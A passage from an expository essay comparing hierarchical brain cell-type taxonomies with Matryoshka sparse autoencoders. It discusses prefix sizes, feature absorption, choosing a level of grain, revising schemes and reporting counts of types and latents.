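| Random prefix lengths | – | Spurious correlation removal and classification from single latents, slightly |

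None of the alternatives was better on every measure. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the exact number of prefixes isn't critical and that five is a reasonable compromise. That seems fair, but the right compromise depends on what a researcher wants from the dictionary. Someone studying general categories might accept worse predictions for less absorption.

Changing the number of prefixes also changed their sizes. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, the shortest prefix had 8,192 latents in the three-prefix design, 2,048 in the standard one and 384 in the ten-prefix one. The experiment can't show whether the number of levels or the size of the coarsest level made the difference.

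The effect on absorption makes sense in either case, because a parent and child in the same block have no protection. If block $b$ contains a share $s_b$ of the latents, the chance that two randomly chosen latents fall in the same block is about

$$\sum_b s_b^2.$$

This is 0.47 with three prefixes, 0.37 with five and 0.23 with ten. Real parents and children aren't random pairs, so the figures are only a rough guide. They still show that even ten prefixes leave many pairs without protection.

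The size-based weights were proportional to the number of latents each prefix adds. With the standard five prefixes, the shortest would get 3% of the total weight instead of 20%. This weighting brought Gemma's predictions up to about the level of an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues still preferred equal weights, because the standard design also catches up on predictions with longer training and at higher L0 values.

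The balance Matryoshka autoencoder of Chanin and colleagues reduces the weight of short prefixes much less than size-based weighting would. Its shortest prefix had 32% of the weight of the longest, instead of 6%. This autoencoder did better than one with equal weights on several measures, so the best weighting may lie between equal and size-based weights.

Drawing prefix lengths at random still involves a choice about grain, because the analyst chooses a probability distribution instead of a list of sizes. Bussmann and colleagues tried random lengths in dictionaries of about 16,000 latents, with three, five or ten prefixes for each batch, and found little difference from fixed lengths. Peter and Søgaard got better results with random lengths. They worked on an earlier layer of the same model and drew every length with equal probability, whereas Bussmann and colleagues used a distribution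 that favours short prefixes. With equal probabilities, only about 3% of the draws are shorter than 1/32 of the dictionary, so the coarsest grains get little training.

In Peter and Søgaard's comparison, fixed prefix lengths also produced a separate plateau in the latents' average squared activation for each block. Random lengths produced no such plateaus and concentrated most of the activation in the earliest latents. With fixed lengths, a latent's closest matches also tended to be in its own block. The levels of a fixed-length dictionary therefore start and end where the researcher put them, and their number doesn't show how many levels the language model has.

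### Choosing a level for each question

Even so, nesting has an advantage over a single clustering or dictionary, because users can choose a grain for each question instead of accepting one for all of them.

Suppose that MapMyCells, the Allen Institute's labelling software, labels a new neuron 100 times, using different subsets of genes, and that 52 of the runs put it in cluster 0326, 44 in cluster 0327 and 4 in cluster 0322. The first two clusters both belong to supertype 0082, and all three belong to subclass 018. So 52% of the runs agree on the cluster, 96% on the supertype and 100% on the subclass. A researcher can record the supertype and leave the cluster open. With a flat list of 5,322 labels, the same result would look like a failure to identify the cell.

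High agreement means the label doesn't depend much on which genes the software uses. Cells far from an arbitrary border also get consistent labels, so high agreement doesn't show that the group is natural.

Most analyses still require choosing a level of the taxonomy. Suppose a laboratory sequences 20,000 cells to find which cell types a disease affects. If the cells are spread evenly, there are about 59 per subclass but only 4 per cluster. To keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%, the laboratory can apply a standard correction, dividing 0.05 by the number of tests. Each test then needs a *p*-value below 0.00015 for 338 subclasses, or below 0.000009 for 5,322 clusters. Testing subclasses is more practical, but if a subclass contains 16 equal clusters and the disease affects only one, the effect shrinks to a sixteenth of its size in the subclass average. The taxonomy includes both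 levels but doesn't show which one matches the disease's effects. Testing every level and reporting the best result would add to the risk of false positives.

A Matryoshka prefix used as a smaller dictionary offers a similar choice, and using the first half of the latents takes about half the computation. But in the comparison by Bussmann and colleagues, ordinary dictionaries of the same size and sparsity explained more of the variance and preserved Gemma's predictions better. The gap in preserving predictions was largest at the coarsest level and shrank as the prefixes got longer.

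Peter and Søgaard's results were more favourable. The first 16,000 or so latents of a Matryoshka dictionary four times as large reconstructed activations better than an ordinary dictionary of about 16,000 latents. But an ordinary dictionary of about 32,000 latents, sorted by importance and cut to the same length, did even better. Peter and Søgaard attribute this to feature splitting in the largest dictionary. The shortest prefix was a quarter of the dictionary in their experiment and a sixteenth in the other, which may explain part of the disagreement.

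Nesting saves a modest amount of training time. If training time is proportional to dictionary size, separate dictionaries of the five standard prefix sizes would take 1.8 times as long to train as the largest alone, compared with about 1.5 times for the Matryoshka version. The greater benefit is that a researcher can move to a finer grain without matching two dictionaries.

The coarse latents are also easier to describe. When Peter and Søgaard had a language model predict activations from its own descriptions of the latents, the average correlation with the true activations was 0.74 for the innermost prefix and 0.57 for the outermost. This gives users a reason to start with the coarse latents, but it doesn't make them purer, since hedging can mix in parts of their children.

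### Correcting a scheme after publication

Researchers can revise a taxonomy without starting again. The Allen Institute's *Cross-Species Basal Ganglia Taxonomy* page lists version 1.0.0, from 2025, and version 1.1.0, from 2026, each with its own identifier. The old files are marked as out of date but remain available, so researchers can still check an analysis that used the first version against it.

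Many people can take part in the revision through the Allen Institute's *HMBA BasalGanglia Jamboree*, an online hub where annotators can reorganise the clusters into meaningful groups and agree on names. The institute's *HMBA BasalGanglia Consensus Taxonomy* records the names that earlier atlases used for the same types. The annotators also need a common procedure so that the levels correspond between species. *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* describes how different groups used the same pipeline to label each species independently, then mapped the results onto one another.

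This kind of revision can be local. Yao and colleagues re-clustered astrocytes and some hindbrain neurons without changing the rest of the taxonomy. Because the cells stay the same, anyone with both sets of labels can also count how many cells from an old group ended up in each new one.

Sparse autoencoders are harder to correct because their latents depend on one another, and further training with extra latents can change the old ones, as it did for Chanin and colleagues. Researchers who want different prefixes usually train a new dictionary, and separate runs can differ as much as Paulo and Belrose's did. A finding about one numbered latent may not apply to any latent in the next version. Each new language model also needs a new dictionary, whereas taxonomists return to the same species.

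Some corrections don't require retraining. Researchers can rewrite a latent's description, or insert latents from a larger dictionary as Bussmann and Leask did. They can also sort the latents by importance. When Peter and Søgaard did this, they got usable prefixes in ordinary dictionaries and improved their Matryoshka dictionary. But sorting can't restore a general latent that training has split.

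### Reporting counts of types and features

A count of cell types should come with its level and version. The Transmitter's *New BRAIN Initiative phase spawns basal ganglia 'parts'* (2026) reports that the basal ganglia contain 61 consensus cell groups, and quotes a neurobiologist who compares the atlas to the parts list in a kit. The comparison suits a reference that other researchers will build on, but a kit has a definite number of parts, while the atlas also divides the basal ganglia into 12 classes and 36 subclasses. The version matters even when the total stays the same. The 2025 preprint and the atlas published in November 2026 both give 61 groups, although the Allen Institute updated the taxonomy between the two.

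For the finest level, readers also need the number of cells and the rule for splitting them. Yao and colleagues found 5,322 clusters in about 4.0 million cells, requiring a marker score of 150 for most cells and 80 for some astrocytes and hindbrain neurons. Reporting the result this way is better than saying "the mouse brain has 5,322 cell types", which leaves out most of what determined the number.

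The total number of latents in a sparse autoencoder is a setting the researcher chooses, so it should never be reported as the number of features in a model. Researchers can instead report how many latents pass a stated test, such as being active on a minimum number of inputs, along with the dictionary size, L0, prefix sizes and loss weights. They should break down scores for interpretability or absorption by prefix, because an average over the whole dictionary mostly reflects the numerous late latents.

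When a finding depends on particular groups or latents, the most useful addition is the result at the next coarser and next finer levels. If a disease seems to affect one subclass, researchers can show whether all its clusters change or only one. If removing a latent changes a model's behaviour, they can repeat the experiment in a dictionary with different prefixes, matching latents by the inputs that activate them. A result that holds at only one level may still be real, but readers should know that it depends on the choice of level.
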